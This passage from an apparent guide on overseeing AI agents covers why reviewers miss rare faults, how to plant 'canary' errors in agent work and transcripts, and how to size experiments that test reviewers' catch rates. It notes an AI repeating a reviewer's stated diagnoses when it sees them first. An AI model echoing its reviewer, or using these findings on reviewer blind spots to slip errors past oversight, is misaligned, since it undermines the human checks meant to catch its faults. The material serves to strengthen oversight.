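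A reviewer who wants a second opinion from the AI should also avoid telling it what they think before it answers. In the trial with 70 doctors, the AI's answer included all three of the doctor's suggested diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when it saw them first, but the two lists overlapped fully in only 3 percent when the AI answered first. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, but they suggest that when an AI agrees with a reviewer, it can be partly repeating what the reviewer told it.

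### Why reviewers miss rare faults

A review procedure can work well in a trial and poorly in daily use because faults are rarer in daily use. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. The miss rate probably rose because people who seldom find anything give up sooner and need more evidence before they say something is there.

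Some of these misses may have been accidental key presses by people who had got used to pressing "no". Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared in a similar task when people could correct their last answer. But it still appeared in later experiments with X-ray images of luggage.

Specialists also miss more in their ordinary work when what they are looking for is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without it into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same scans in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent.

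The effect may differ in size for agent logs, because reading a log is not a visual search. But a reviewer who has approved 40 sound pieces of work in a row has the same reasons to stop looking early. In most of the experiments on explanations and reasoning traces, a fifth to a half of the answers were wrong, and in some even more were. Their catch rates therefore probably overstate the share of errors that reviewers would catch from an agent that is usually right.

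Airports deal with this problem by using software that inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener flags the inserted image, the software reveals that it was fake, and the screener can then check the real bag. The software also alerts screeners when they miss one. This gives the airport a record of how many inserted threats its screeners catch, and the screeners find something often enough to keep looking.

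### Planting faults in an agent's work

Mitchell and colleagues propose the same method for people who oversee agents and call the planted errors canaries. A missed canary is direct evidence that reviewing has become less effective. Other warning signs are ambiguous. Reviewers who spend less time on each piece of work, for example, may be getting careless or more skilled.

The planted faults should resemble those that agents produce, so the best source is a team's own list of past failures. Examples from other reports of agents' work include a guessed price, a search that missed the lower half of a page, and a payment that never took place. A spelling mistake or a crashed program would be easier to catch. A good planted fault passes the usual checks, would matter if it got through, and leaves enough evidence for a careful reviewer to find it in the time available. Two people who know the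 subject should agree that it is a fault before anyone uses it in a test.

The transcript has to match the flawed work. If a tester deletes 341 people by hand from a sound donor list, the log will still show the correct number of rows, and a reviewer can catch the fault by comparing the log with the list. That is worth testing, but to reproduce the charity's problem, the tester tells an agent to match donors by email address, lets it do the whole job, and removes the instruction from the record. The reasoning, log and report will then agree with one another and with the flawed list, as they would if the agent had made the mistake without being told to.

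The team then mixes the flawed pieces into the ordinary stream of work, along with pieces that specialists have checked thoroughly and found correct. The team needs the checked pieces to measure how often reviewers accept correct work, since some of the agent's ordinary output will have faults that nobody planted. For each planted piece, the team should record the reviewer's decision and the reason for it, because a reviewer might reject the donor list over its column headings without noticing that donors are missing.

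A test that opens with a fault will miss the trust that builds up in normal use. A study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the literature review *Augmentation or erosion?*, gave 27 radiologists ten correct suggestions about breast scans to establish trust, then planted errors in 12 of the next 40. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. Ten good results are easy to arrange before the first planted fault.

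Planted faults must never do real harm. In Anthropic's experiment, only the text of the request changed, and approving it ran nothing dangerous. If a reviewer approves finished work that contains a planted fault, software can block the work before anyone uses it and show the reviewer what was wrong.

Reviewers should know that the team plants faults, though not where or when. This may make them more careful than usual, but in the long run that is a benefit. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff. A score that affects someone's pay also gives them a reason to learn what planted faults look like instead of checking the work. The team should therefore regularly replace old planted faults with new ones, and compare the results with the real faults that customers or colleagues report later.

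### Testing whether the transcript helps

Planted faults can also settle whether a transcript helps a particular team. All reviewers get the request, the finished work, the tools to check it and the same time per piece, but only half of them, chosen at random, get the transcript. Every piece goes to reviewers in both groups. Suppose these are the results:

| | Correct work accepted | Flawed work accepted | Flaws caught |
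|---|---|---|---|
| Without the transcript | 75% | 40% | 60% |
| With the transcript | 85% | 60% | 40% |

If a tenth of the agent's work is flawed, then for every 1,000 pieces the transcript leads reviewers to accept 90 more correct ones and 20 more flawed ones. It is worth showing only if accepting a flaw does less than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting correct work. (By the usual measure of sensitivity, d′, reviewers have also become slightly worse at telling the two apart, from 0.93 to 0.78.)

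A difference as large as 60 against 40 percent can still arise by chance in a small test. The usual standard is a test that would detect a real difference 80 percent of the time and would raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time if there were none. For catch rates p₁ and p₂ with an average of p̄, the number of reviews of flawed work that each group needs is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × p̄ × (1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

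The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.4 and p̄ = 0.5, the part in square brackets is about 1.97. Its square is 3.87, and dividing by 0.04 gives 97 reviews per group.

This assumes that the reviews are independent, which is true only if each person reviews one flawed piece. When the same person reviews several, the results resemble one another because some people are more careful than others. The correlation between one person's results, written ρ, measures this resemblance. If each person reviews m flawed pieces, the number of reviews has to grow by a factor of:

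1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With eight flawed pieces per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.7, so each group needs 165 reviews instead of 97. The next table shows how the number of people changes:

| Flawed pieces per reviewer | Reviews of flawed work per group | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 97 |
| 4 | 127 | 32 |
| 8 | 165 | 21 |
| 20 | 282 | 15 |

Each extra piece per person helps less than the one before. At this correlation, each group needs at least about ten people, however many pieces each person reviews. Smaller differences are much harder to detect. To distinguish 60 percent from 50 percent, each group would need 388 independent reviews, or about 83 people reviewing eight flawed pieces each.

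The calculation accounts for differences between reviewers but not between faults. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment showed that some faults are far harder to find than others. If everyone sees the same eight faults, a clear result may apply only to those eight. It is better to prepare a few dozen faults and give each reviewer a different selection.

Because of the rarity effect, the team has to compromise between a realistic fault rate and a short test. If one piece in 20 is flawed, a reviewer must check 160 pieces to see eight flawed ones, which takes almost 27 hours at ten minutes each. If half are flawed, the reviewer needs only 16 pieces and less than three hours. The shorter test can still show which format works better, provided that rarity affects both formats about equally. To estimate how many faults reviewers catch in normal work, the team needs the longer test, spread over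 weeks or months.

A charity with two reviewers can't run the comparison, but it can still roughly estimate their catch rate by planting ten faults. If the reviewers miss all ten, their true catch rate is very unlikely to be above 26 percent, and the charity shouldn't rely on them to catch this kind of fault. If they catch all ten, the rate is probably above 74 percent. If they catch five, it could be anywhere from about 24 to 76 percent, and the charity should plant more faults before it draws a conclusion.
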